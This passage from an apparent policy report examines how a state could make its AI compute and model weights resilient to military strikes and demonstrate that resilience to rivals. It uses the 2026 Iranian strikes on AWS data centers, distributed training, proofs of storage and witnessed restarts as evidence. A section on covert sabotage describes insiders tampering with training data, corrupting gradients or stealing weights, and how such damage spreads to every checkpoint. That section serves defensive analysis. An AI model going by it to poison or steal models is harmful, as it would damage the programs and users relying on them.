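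On the simplest reading, revealing resilience failed to deter the attacks. Iran said it was building Fordow to survive an attack, inspectors confirmed the plant existed, and Iran's enemies could see that it was deep underground. They attacked Fordow anyway, and attacked Iran again after learning that the first raid might have gained them only months. Anyone who argues that a frightened and powerful enemy will hold back if shown that a strike would gain only a short delay has to explain these attacks.

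The other reading is that Iran had too little resilience and relied on the kinds that an attacker could study. Its three operating plants were at two known sites, which the United States could hit in one night. Fordow's depth and air shafts were visible. The uranium stock and any spare centrifuges did the most to make the program hard to destroy, but Iran never showed that they would survive a strike. Iran also couldn't credibly threaten to punish an attacker. North Korea's exposed reactor survived the 1994 crisis, when North Korean guns could reach Seoul. Iran's plants were much better protected, but by 2025 Iran had lost much of its own ability to retaliate.

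The second reading fits the details better, although it is easy to say after any failure that the defender should have had more of everything. That reading also can't explain the whole case, because Iran's program became more hidden between the two wars, and probably more dispersed, yet the second war still happened. Iran had concealed its uranium without giving its enemies any reason to think they could tolerate not knowing where it was.

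The United States became more cautious in the fall of 2026. On 9 November, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported that Trump had given his clearest sign yet that diplomacy might avert another major round of fighting. Two days later, *Iran Will Not Allow Enriched Nuclear Material to Leave the Country* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) quoted Iran's security chief as refusing to export any enriched uranium and threatening consequences if Iran were struck again, while American officials played down the need for new strikes. Pickaxe Mountain's depth may have contributed to this restraint, but analysts linked Trump's softer tone to his party's recent loss in the midterm elections.

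## What a state could show about redundant AI computing capacity

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Debris from another strike damaged a third AWS data center, in Bahrain. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defense institute RUSI, nobody had used physical force against public cloud infrastructure before. These were general-purpose data centers that served banks, payment firms and delivery apps, not the giant campuses where companies train advanced AI models. But AWS had designed its network to survive the loss of a data center, so the strikes are the best evidence so far of how redundant computing capacity fares in a war.

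### Why the backups failed together

AWS divides its network into regions, each with at least three availability zones that can take over one another's work. The zones in a region are separate but lie within 100 kilometers of each other so that data can pass between them almost instantly (Chan, *Iran’s revenge*, 2026). The attack put two of the UAE's three zones out of action and impaired one in Bahrain (Christian, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, 2026).

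This arrangement works well against accidents. Suppose each zone has a one in a thousand chance of a serious fire or power failure on any given day. If these accidents are independent, at least two of three zones will fail on the same day about once in 900 years. But an attacker can make them fail on the same morning. A distance of 100 kilometers between zones is plenty to protect against a shared fire or flood, but it adds little protection against drones launched from Iran.

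The surviving zone also had too little capacity for the whole workload. Three zones that each run at two thirds of capacity can still handle all their work after losing one zone, but only half of it after losing two. AWS said the UAE's third zone was operating normally, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the damaged zones (Nation Thailand).

Recovery took far longer than the first reports suggested. AWS said in early March that it was making progress in the UAE. On 30 April it still could not support customers in the UAE or Bahrain and expected repairs to take several more months, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). On 15 September it announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Some of the damage may date from later attacks, since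 Iran struck the Bahrain site again on 1 April and in July. AWS explained that the damage in Bahrain covered several zones and exceeded what it had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

AWS said that most customers had meanwhile resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy (statement quoted in Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The strikes therefore disrupted a company with a backup in Europe only temporarily, while a company without one suffered a permanent loss. Christian notes that some banks, hospitals and government agencies could not legally move their data abroad, so they had to wait for the local sites to recover. A government that relies on foreign capacity as a reserve would need to change such laws before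 a war.

Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran attacked the Bahrain site to reveal the site's role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities", as Kahn reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). The US military runs some of its work on AWS, but RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these particular buildings. RUSI suggests Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life there.

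The July attack is more revealing about deterrence, because dispersal protected Amazon's customers but didn't prevent a retaliatory attack. Iranian state media said that cruise missiles had destroyed the Bahrain site in retaliation for the American bombing of a nuclear power plant under construction. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026) found no effect on Amazon's services, because the company had moved its customers months earlier. Amazon had publicly told them to leave, so Iran had good reason to expect very little disruption.

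### Where the compute is and who can see it

Advanced AI depends on a few very large sites. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates their size from satellite images, building permits and company statements. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. Its current figures for the five largest American sites and for Huawei's campus at Horinger, one of the largest known in China, are:

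| Site | Main companies | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI and Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic and Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW |

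The five American sites have about 28 percent of the power capacity at the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers. Losing one of them could badly set back the company that relied on it but would leave the United States with most of its compute. The country is therefore more resilient than any of its AI companies, if the government could make competitors share their chips in an emergency.

Horinger has about 5.5 percent of Colossus 2's compute, which would rise to 7 percent when another building opens, as Epoch AI expects in December. China may soon have larger sites. TechNode (2026) reported that the AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, to run finished models rather than train new ones. China also has a national plan to spread computing across the country. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports that it had 633 large data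 centers and 14 national supercomputing centers in 2023. Ordinary computing is therefore widely dispersed, but a data center without AI chips would be little use for replacing Horinger.

Commercial satellites can follow a site like Horinger closely. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the start of work there to October 2023, when builders cleared the land. It judged that one building had begun operating because moving fans on its cooling towers left colored streaks in the images. It reached the same conclusion about another building because cars had also appeared outside. Nine months later, water vapor above the towers was a sign that the first building was still running. Analysts can estimate how much power the chips use from the size and number of the cooling units, but they can't see what the chips are computing.

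A state will therefore find it hard to keep a frontier campus secret, but it may manage to hide a smaller reserve. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its database's coverage at 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest may simply be in ordinary data centers that nobody has studied yet, and intelligence agencies have better satellites than Epoch AI, as well as other sources. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, a large AI data center under construction near Abu Dhabi. The site's location was not publicly known, but two people familiar with the project confirmed that it was near Al Dhafra air base, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

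### A second campus that can take over

The simplest way to protect a training run is to have another campus ready to continue it. During training, software regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the unfinished weights and the other numbers needed to resume. If the main campus sends a checkpoint to the second one every hour, an attack on the main campus destroys at most an hour of progress, and training pauses until engineers restart it at the second.

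The size of the second campus matters more. If the run had T days left and the second campus has a share s of the main one's compute, the delay is

T × (1/s − 1) + the time needed to restart.

If a training run has 60 days left when it moves to a second campus half as large, it finishes 60 days late, plus the time needed to restart. With a second campus of equal size, the restart would be the only delay.

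Full duplication is expensive. The first phase of Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion, so an idle duplicate would cost about the same. But the second campus can answer users' requests in normal times and switch to training only in an emergency. The main drawback is then worse service for customers after an attack. The second campus also has to be suitable for training, which requires fast connections among very large numbers of chips. DeepSeek's planned site might be a poor substitute for a training campus if Huawei designs the site's network only for running models.

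American companies already have some of this flexibility. Anthropic uses both Amazon's New Carlisle and SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI. However, Amazon's sites use its own Trainium chips and Google's use its TPUs, while Microsoft and Meta mainly use Nvidia chips. Engineers have to adapt and test the software before they can move a run from one type of chip to another.

The most convincing demonstration would be a drill in which the owner lets observers into the main campus, shuts the campus down in front of them and shows that it can still do a large amount of computing elsewhere. This would cost a wealthy program little. If a $30 billion campus has a useful life of five years, losing a day of work costs about $16 million. A program without a reserve could not complete the drill unless it borrowed capacity elsewhere.

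The observers wouldn't need to visit the reserve, because they could test it from a distance. AI chips spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The observers choose two tables, A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and ask for their product C. Calculating it in the usual way takes about 2n³ operations. Checking it takes far fewer with a method that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s. The observers pick a random column of numbers r and test whether

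A(Br) = Cr.

Checking an answer takes about 6n² operations, which is about 33,000 times less work than producing it when n is 100,000. The owner could send a short digital fingerprint of each answer before a deadline, and then the full answers to a few tasks that observers select at random. An owner who had done only half the work would have about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten such checks.

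The test would reveal the size of the reserve but not its location, provided the state sends all the answers through one office. No government is known to have tried this, and it has a serious gap. Observers would learn how much compute the state can use that day, but not how many sites hold it or who owns it. A state could rent chips abroad for the test and lose them when a war starts. To count the sites, observers could place devices near them and measure how quickly each site replies. A signal in fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than a millisecond, the site must be less than 100 kilometers away. But this would also show the rival roughly where the sites are.

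### Training across distant sites

A program can train one model at several sites at once instead of keeping a campus in reserve, but this does not automatically make the run harder to stop. In ordinary training, all the chips must finish a step and combine their results before any of them starts the next. If four sites train a model this way, losing one halts the other three until engineers reorganize the run. Without suitable software, spreading out the run can therefore give an attacker four places where a single hit would interrupt all of it.

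Communication is another difficulty. A model with 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, takes up 24 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending one set of updates that size over a five-gigabit-per-second link takes about 38 seconds. If each training step lasts three seconds, the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, reduces the waiting. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), sites that communicate once every H steps need to synchronize roughly H times less often. With H at 100, the sites in the example would do five minutes of work for each 38-second exchange, and they can do both at once.

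*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) introduced a newer version that also lets the remaining sites keep training when one fails. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), researchers used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of two to five gigabits per second. It needed 236 times less bandwidth than conventional training, and the model performed as well on standard language tests as one trained at a single site. If a site failed, the run lost only the work that site had done since the last exchange.

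This is the most encouraging result so far for a state that fears an attack on its program. If one of four equal sites were lost, a run with 90 days left would take 120, assuming the other three continued at the same speed. But a model with 12 billion parameters is small by current standards. A model a hundred times larger would need more than an hour for each exchange over the same links, so its owner would need much faster connections or still fewer exchanges. *A Link Budget for Learning* (2026) discusses what such training requires from long-distance fiber.

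It is also unsettled how much quality is lost by training across sites. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* cites earlier evidence that DiLoCo can match or improve on ordinary training with the same compute, but finds that merging the sites' work less often makes the merging less effective. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) drops the requirement that all the sites agree exactly after each round. In its experiments, chips spent more of their time working and training coped better with communication failures. The results were comparable to those of standard DiLoCo or closely matched them.

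Large companies are interested in training across several campuses mainly because no single place can supply enough power. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes this kind of training as a growing focus of the industry and points to Google's groups of sites around Omaha and Columbus. Campuses in the same metropolitan area are easier to connect, but like AWS's zones in the UAE, they protect a training run much better against a local fire than against an air raid.

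China has publicized its own distributed network. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, says that the network links 40 cities and repeats the claim that it is 98 percent as efficient as a single data center. Even if this is true, the figure depends on the workload, because engineers can divide many small, separate jobs among distant cities with almost no loss of efficiency, but a single large training run is much harder to divide.

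To make such a claim believable, the owner could let observers disconnect a site of their choice during a training run and watch whether the model kept improving. The observers would learn how many sites were taking part, and might learn something about the model's size and the training method. They would also have to check that the run was genuine, since an owner could replay the results of an earlier run or do all the work at a single campus. Giving the sites fresh training data on the day would rule out a simple replay, and satellites could show whether the cooling systems at the other sites were under load.

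### Spare chips and equipment

A program without spare campuses can still shorten the delay by storing spare parts. Data centers depend on cooling units and generators that often stand in the open, so an attack may shut down a site without destroying its chips. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, who said that damage to the cooling alone could take a site fully offline. If the chips survive, spare equipment might bring the site back in weeks. Large transformers, which convert grid power to a voltage the site can use, are especially worth storing because manufacturers build them to order and buyers often wait a year or more.

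Storing chips is less attractive than running them at another campus, where they provide the same insurance while doing useful work. Since August 2024, the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months. If this continued, a stock of chips that could equip the world's largest site today would equip only a quarter of the largest one in fourteen months, and it would have earned its owner nothing.

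For a growing program, new deliveries may matter more than any stockpile. Suppose a program and its rivals each double their compute every seven months, and a raid destroys all of the program's compute. If factories keep delivering as planned and there are undamaged buildings to put the chips in, the program will be back to its earlier level after seven months. If the raid destroys half, recovery will take about four months. The program will still have lost ground because its rivals kept growing, but the attacker gains much less than the amount of compute destroyed would suggest.

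This calculation is much less favorable to China. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow from 81,000 H100-equivalents to 141,000 by February 2028, so the planned additions would not replace the current capacity if it were lost. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's usable supply in 2026 at 73 times Huawei's. For Huawei, a reserve of memory might be more valuable than a reserve of transformers, but the shortage makes it harder to set any aside.

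An owner could show its spares by opening a warehouse. Visitors would learn where it was and who had supplied the parts, so the owner might move the stock afterward. Crates are easy to fill with broken or obsolete chips, but sampling makes this risky. If a share f of the crates are fake and visitors pick k at random, the chance that they find only genuine ones is about

(1 − f)^k.

If half the crates are fake, visitors who pick ten at random will miss the fakes only about once in a thousand times. If a tenth are fake, they will miss them 35 percent of the time, but the exaggeration hardly matters because 90 percent of the stock is genuine. The visitors would have to run the chips as well as look at them.

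To prove that working chips in a warehouse can be installed quickly, their owner would need to demonstrate a timed repair like the one described earlier for a centrifuge plant. The repair would also show visitors which parts take longest, which an attacker would want to know.

### Putting data centers underground

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, estimates that an underground data center takes three to five times as long to build as one above ground and would raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Companies can now build a working AI site on empty land in less than two years, so a buried one might take up to six to ten years.

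The UAE may provide the first real test of these figures. Its AI campus was supposed to occupy 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi and eventually use five gigawatts. After the Iranian attacks, officials began revising the plan, and the project will now probably consist of data centers spread across the country, according to The Straits Times. Officials are considering putting some of the centers underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those that hold military data, inside mountains. They also plan to add air defenses and will probably add blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. Reuters could not determine how much the changes would add to the cost or construction time. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned.

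Data centers already operate in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers in the United States, China and Europe. They show that burial can be practical where the underground space already exists. But a site that stores company records needs far less power than one that trains AI models, so these examples provide little evidence about the cost of burying a gigawatt data center.

A rough calculation suggests that the cost estimate is too high for a single large site, though not for a whole national program. Suppose that $20 billion of the $30 billion for a one-gigawatt cluster pays for chips and the equipment that connects them, and $10 billion for buildings, power and cooling. Burial would not change the price of the chips and connecting equipment, so even if it made everything else five times as expensive, the total would be $70 billion. Burying all five gigawatts of the Emirati campus would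 then cost $350 billion, compared with $150 billion on the surface. The split is an assumption, but the total reaches several hundred billion only for a program of about this size. A state could also bury one hall for its most important work and leave the rest on the surface.

The time estimate is harder to dispute. Tunneling is slow, and a program in a race may be unwilling to wait even two extra years. The UAE appears to have already decided not to wait, since it expects to build the first phase on the surface as planned, with some added protection. A state with suitable mines or tunnels could start sooner.

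Burial also protects a data center less than it protects a centrifuge plant. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a one-gigawatt hall must remove about a gigawatt of heat continuously. It needs large connections to the surface for power and cooling, and an attacker may be able to stop the work by hitting these, without reaching the chips. The main benefit of burial is that the chips would probably survive. They are the most expensive part of the site and, for a country like China, the hardest to replace. A buried hall therefore works best with a stock of spare cooling and power equipment.

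An owner can reveal a buried hall with little effort, because satellites can watch the digging and the waste heat will later show that something inside is using power. But heat isn't proof of computing. At $50 per megawatt-hour, an owner could run 100 megawatts of electric heaters for a year for about $44 million. At Horinger's cost per megawatt, a real data center of that size would cost nearly $3.8 billion. A bluffer could therefore imitate a year of that heat for a little over 1 percent of the data center's price, plus the cost of the tunnel. Visitors could check whether the hall contained computers, but they would also see the entrances, the depth and the cooling system. The computing test could establish that the chips existed without the owner letting anyone in, provided that the owner shut down its other sites.

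### Which disclosures would work best

The table ranks the disclosures by how much each should lower a rival's estimate of the delay an attack could cause, relative to how much sensitive information it would reveal.

| Rank | What the owner shows | What the rival learns | How a bluffer could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A timed computing test with the main campuses shut down | The size of the reserve | By renting or borrowing chips |
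| 2 | A training run that continues after observers disconnect a site | The number of sites, their links and something about the model | By replaying an old run or using one hidden campus |
| 3 | Spare parts that observers sample, with a timed repair | The warehouse, the suppliers and the slowest repairs | By borrowing stock or preparing an easy repair |
| 4 | A buried hall | The location, the entrances and the surface equipment | By leaving it empty and running heaters |
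| 5 | Published totals and efficiency figures | Almost nothing | By making them up |

The computing test ranks first because it measures the capacity that would remain if the known campuses were gone, and the owner need not reveal where that capacity is. A distributed run might reduce the delay even more, but researchers have tested the method only on fairly small models, and the participating sites become obvious targets. Spare parts rank above a buried hall mainly because they are cheaper and available sooner.

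The order would change for a country with a single large campus. Shutting the campus down would leave it little computing capacity, so spare equipment would come first, and burial might be worth the wait. Dispersal would also be slow. The UAE has to negotiate with foreign partners over each part of its plan. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, a Tom's Hardware article citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the fifth of the campus it was expected to take.

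Published figures have a little value because outsiders can compare them with satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one independent way to verify future AI agreements. If a government reports the power capacity of twenty sites and analysts find the right number of cooling units at each, its statements about a twenty-first will be a little more believable. But the match doesn't prove those statements, and it gives a potential attacker a verified list of twenty targets.

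### Failures that extra campuses don't prevent

Adding campuses helps only against attacks that must disable each one separately. Suppose an attacker has a 20 percent chance of disabling any one campus, and the outcomes are independent. The chance of disabling all four is 0.16 percent. If there is also a 5 percent chance that something they all depend on fails, the chance of losing all four rises to about 5.2 percent. Building four more campuses would lower the chance of losing them all only to 5 percent. At that point, the owner would gain much more by spending on the shared weakness.

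Power is the most visible shared dependency. Epoch AI covers 15 large sites in Texas, and most of the state is on its own electricity grid, so a long grid failure could affect many campuses at once. Generators at each site reduce the danger for as long as they have fuel. An owner could show this fairly safely by disconnecting a campus from the grid for a week, though the rival would then know to study the fuel supply.

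Networks matter most to programs that spread their work over several sites or keep their reserve abroad. Kahn reports that seventeen submarine cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. If the cables were cut, a Gulf state that relied on computers in Europe might find them hard to reach, even if they were undamaged. A reserve campus with its own recent checkpoint could at least keep training without a connection to the other sites.

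Chip factories determine how soon the owner can replace the lost campuses, but not whether the surviving ones can run. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and only a few companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. A war that stopped these deliveries would extend the seven-month recovery in the earlier example to several years. Both sides would probably suffer, but the delay would do less harm to a country with more chips already installed.

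Staff are a less obvious limit, because fairly few people can rescue a failing training run and they often work in the same few offices. A government could train a second team and have it run the reserve campus during a drill without the main team. This would be good evidence that the program did not depend on a few individuals, but observers would have to meet the second team, whose members might then become targets.

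Common software may be the most serious shared weakness. Campuses are easier to manage if they all use the same programs for assigning work, updating machines and controlling the cooling, but then one faulty update can stop them all. Chan notes that earlier software failures at AWS caused global outages, whereas the drone strikes caused only local disruption. The covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues foresee could exploit the same weakness. An owner could use different software at the reserve campus, but this would mean more work and slower transfers between sites.

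A state would find it very hard to show a rival that no such weakness remained. The people running an AI program could be as wrong about their computers as the Soviet Union was about its submarines in the 1960s. The computing test would not correct the mistake, because a reserve that an intruder had already compromised could still answer every question on time. A rival that knew of the intrusion would conclude that the reserve was no obstacle.

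## What a state could show about copies of model weights

A reserve campus costs billions of dollars, but a copy of the model it would run fits on a pocket-sized drive. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, about the capacity of a good laptop drive. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is a download of only 1.56 terabytes, or little more than half a byte per parameter, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. When Amazon helped Ukraine move government data abroad in 2022, it used suitcase-sized storage units that held up to 80 terabytes each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022). Each unit could hold 40 copies of a two-terabyte model.

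A checkpoint from an unfinished training run is larger than the finished weights, because resuming the run requires extra numbers for each parameter. With common training methods, a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up about 14 terabytes, so saving one a day for 60 days would fill eleven of Amazon's units. That is still very little equipment to hide. Analysts can find a data center from satellite images of its cooling towers, but they can't find a drive in an office safe that way.

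### What a copy saves

Copies of model weights help a program most when it also has spare compute, because a copy preserves work but doesn't replace the hardware needed to continue it. Suppose a raid destroys a campus 60 days into a 90-day training run, and the owner needs 20 months to rebuild. A recent checkpoint that survives elsewhere would cut the model's delay from 22 months to about 20, which may not matter much to an attacker. But if the owner has an equally large second campus ready, the same checkpoint would cut the delay from two months to a few hours.

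Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can hold a two-terabyte model, and a small server room could run it for a few users. Serving millions of people, or running thousands of automated researchers, would take far more chips. An attacker that wants to prevent a model from ever being used therefore has a much better chance before training ends than afterward.

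Copies of the weights don't replace the engineers, and the weights alone aren't enough to work out how to train a better model. If the owner loses its compute and staff, it still has the model, but rivals will soon have better ones.

### Damage that every copy inherits

Backups are little help against covert corruption. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that insiders could tamper with the weights or the training data. Hackers could corrupt the gradients, the corrections that training applies to the parameters at each step, or disrupt the software that handles faulty chips. Because training results are hard to predict, the owner might blame a disappointing model on bad luck. If the tampering starts on day 20 of training, every later checkpoint and every copy of the finished model will carry its effects.

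Integrity checks solve part of this problem. A cryptographic fingerprint, or *hash*, is a short string that a standard procedure calculates from a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. If someone alters a stored copy, its fingerprint will no longer match the owner's record, but the check won't detect damage that was already there when the owner saved the model.

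To undo damage from tampering during training, the owner has to return to a checkpoint saved before the tampering began and retrain from there. An owner who discovers on day 70 that the tampering began on day 20 loses 50 days of work, or all 70 if the only checkpoints kept are from the last week.

An owner with a reliable test for the damage can quickly find the last undamaged checkpoint. With 64 daily checkpoints, it needs only six tests if it tests the middle one, discards half of the range and repeats. Devising the test is much harder, because a careful saboteur will make the damage look like ordinary poor performance. The owner can also repeat a short stretch of training from one checkpoint, using different machines and data it has checked, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Small numerical differences are normal, so it would have to know how large a difference to expect.

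Intruders may attack the backups too. In December 2024 hackers disabled many of Ukraine's state registers. The pro-Russian group XakNet claimed to have broken in through a contractor and deleted both the main databases and backup copies in Poland, The Record reported. The justice minister said no data had been lost, according to Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact*. Even so, the ministry did not announce the return of the last critical registers until 20 January, a month after the 19 December attack, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine*.

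In an interview with Estonia's information security authority, the head of Ukraine's cybersecurity agency concluded that backups must be kept in an isolated environment (RIA's *Head of SSSCIP*). For model weights, this could mean a drive that stays unplugged except when staff add a new checkpoint. The safest copies would then usually be somewhat out of date.

### Proving that a file exists

A rival will usually assume that an AI program has backups. If the rival is already 99 percent sure, perfect proof can raise its confidence by only one percentage point. It is more useful to prove a specific claim, for example that last week's checkpoint is safe outside the main campus.

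The owner could begin by publishing the checkpoint's fingerprint, typically 64 characters long. If the owner later restarts training from a file with this fingerprint, observers will know that the file already existed when the fingerprint was published. Until then, the fingerprint proves nothing, because an owner with no checkpoint could publish 64 random characters.

Observers could next ask questions that only a holder of the file can answer. Computer scientists developed such tests for customers who want to check that a storage company still has their data. *Multi-prover Proof-of-Retrievability* (2016) describes the basic arrangement, in which the customer keeps only a short private fingerprint and uses it to audit the company. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In *provable data possession*,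 the customer challenges a random selection of blocks from the file, and the company returns one short combined answer. A *proof of retrievability* is stronger, because a company that passes must hold enough data to recover the whole file.

The number of blocks sampled can be small, by the same arithmetic as for sampling crates of spare chips. Detecting a 1 percent loss with 99 percent confidence takes about 460 blocks. If the owner first adds enough redundancy to rebuild the file after losing a tenth of it, only larger losses matter, and 44 blocks are enough.

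A storage customer prepares the file before handing it over, but a rival has never seen the weights and shouldn't see them. The owner can instead use a Merkle tree, which combines the fingerprints of all the blocks into one. After the owner publishes this combined fingerprint, observers can check any revealed block against it. Revealing 460 blocks of four kilobytes would expose about a millionth of a two-terabyte model.

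Passing this test proves that the owner can currently access the file it committed to. Observers see only scattered fragments, so they can't tell whether the file is a model or two terabytes of random numbers. They also can't tell how many copies exist.

### Proving that copies are far apart

The location of the copies is the hardest thing to prove and the most important, because one bomb can destroy every copy in a room. Benson, Dowsley and Shacham (2011), in *Do You Know Where Your Cloud Files Are?*, pointed out that standard tests show that a file is available now, but not that it is stored on several drives or in several data centers.

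*Proofs of Replicated Storage Without Timing Assumptions* (Damgård, Ganesh and Orlandi, 2018) considers servers that are each supposed to store a copy of the same data but secretly share one. One way to catch them is to encode each copy differently, so that a server holding one version cannot readily answer questions about another. According to Garg, Lu and Waters (2020), such systems originally relied on precise assumptions about how long encoding a copy takes. In the newer kind, the customer prepares the copies using secret random numbers.

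The newer kind would not convince a rival, because the state that owns the weights would be both customer and storage company. It would know the secret and could produce any encoded copy on demand from a single original. The rival's inspectors could do the encoding themselves, but their machine would have to read the weights.

Even a sound proof that ten copies exist would be weak evidence that the model could survive a strike, because ten copies of a two-terabyte model fit on one large hard drive. In *GoAT*, Maram, Bentov and colleagues (2021) raise this objection and propose proving that a file lies within a particular geographic boundary. An owner could repeat the proof for several regions.

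Observers can use response times to count copies, as they could to count data centers. Suppose an owner claims to have copies at two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. Observers beside each site ask about different random blocks of the weights at the same moment. A signal in fiber needs at least ten milliseconds to reach the other site and return. If both sites answer correctly within five milliseconds, neither can have fetched its answer from the other, so there must be at least two copies.

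Checking from a distance is much less reliable. *GeoFINDR* (2025), which proposes its own method for locating rented cloud computers, calls verifying where cloud data really are "virtually impossible and never 100% reliable anyway". Observers at the sites avoid many of these difficulties, but the owner has to tell them where the sites are. This gives away less than revealing a tunnel, because the owner can move the drive that afternoon. As with a missile submarine in port, the rival learns where the copy was, which may not help it a week later. The rival also can't be sure that the owner won't put both drives in the same building after the observers leave.

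### A witnessed restart

The most convincing demonstration is to restart training from a backup while observers watch. The observers choose a checkpoint from a list of published fingerprints, and the owner disconnects the main campus. Engineers then fetch the file and load it at another data center. At five gigabits per second, transferring a 14-terabyte checkpoint would take a little over six hours. The observers check the file's fingerprint, test the model on their own questions, and watch the training for a day to see whether the model keeps improving from where it left off.

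A state bluffing with two terabytes of random numbers would fail the drill at once. The drill also tests whether the staff can find the right software and settings, which a possession test does not. But one surviving copy is enough to pass, so the observers learn nothing about the others. A model with subtle damage could also pass.

The main drawback for the owner is that the observers learn how capable the model is. The owner could use last year's model instead, which would demonstrate the procedure and the staff's skill without exposing the newest model. The rival would then have to trust that the newest model has backups too.

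### Every copy is another thing to steal

Keeping more copies of the weights makes it less likely that an attack destroys them all, but more likely that a thief steals one. Suppose an attack has a 50 percent chance of destroying each copy, a thief has a 2 percent chance each year of stealing the copy at any one site, and all these outcomes are independent.

| What the owner stores, each item at a different site | Chance that an attack leaves too little to recover the model | Chance that a thief gets the model within a year |
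|---|---|---|
| 1 full copy | 50% | 2% |
| 3 full copies | 12.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 full copies | 3.1% | 9.6% |
| 10 full copies | 0.1% | 18% |
| 10 partial shares, any 3 of which rebuild the model | 5.5% | 0.09% |

After the first few full copies, each new one adds little to the chance that the weights survive a strike but still raises the risk of theft. Splitting the file across ten sites, so that any three pieces can rebuild it, is a better compromise because the owner can lose seven sites and a thief has to steal from three. HAIL, one of the systems described in *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts*, similarly spreads a file over several providers and lets the customer check and restore it. Splitting protects less against theft if one corrupt employee can enter every site.

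Encryption also makes a stolen copy useless without the key. The owner can divide the key among several officials so that no single one can unlock the model, but if too many of them die in an attack, the survivors can't unlock any of the copies. Encrypted weights look like random numbers, so a rival can't tell a real backup from a fake until the owner unlocks it for a restart.

Ordinary security measures can conflict with backups. For example, an owner can limit how fast data leave the machines that hold the weights. At 100 megabits per second, a thief would need nearly two days to extract two terabytes, which gives guards time to notice. But sending a backup to a distant site requires an exception to the limit, and a thief who finds the exception can use it too. Carrying the backup on a drive by hand avoids the need for an exception, but the drive could be lost.

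Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. They referred readers to RAND's 2024 study of how to secure model weights. They also expected that AI's progress in hacking and cyberdefense could change the balance, but didn't predict which side would gain.

Theft can be a form of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues put stealing weights on the same rung of their escalation ladder as secretly degrading a training run. A reader defending their proposal in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article explained that theft narrows the gap between the two states. The owner still has its model but has lost some of its lead, which backups can't restore. A rival that can steal the weights may also see less need to bomb the data center. For a state that is well ahead, the added risk of theft from the fifth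 copy could therefore outweigh its value as a backup.

### Two countries that sent their data abroad

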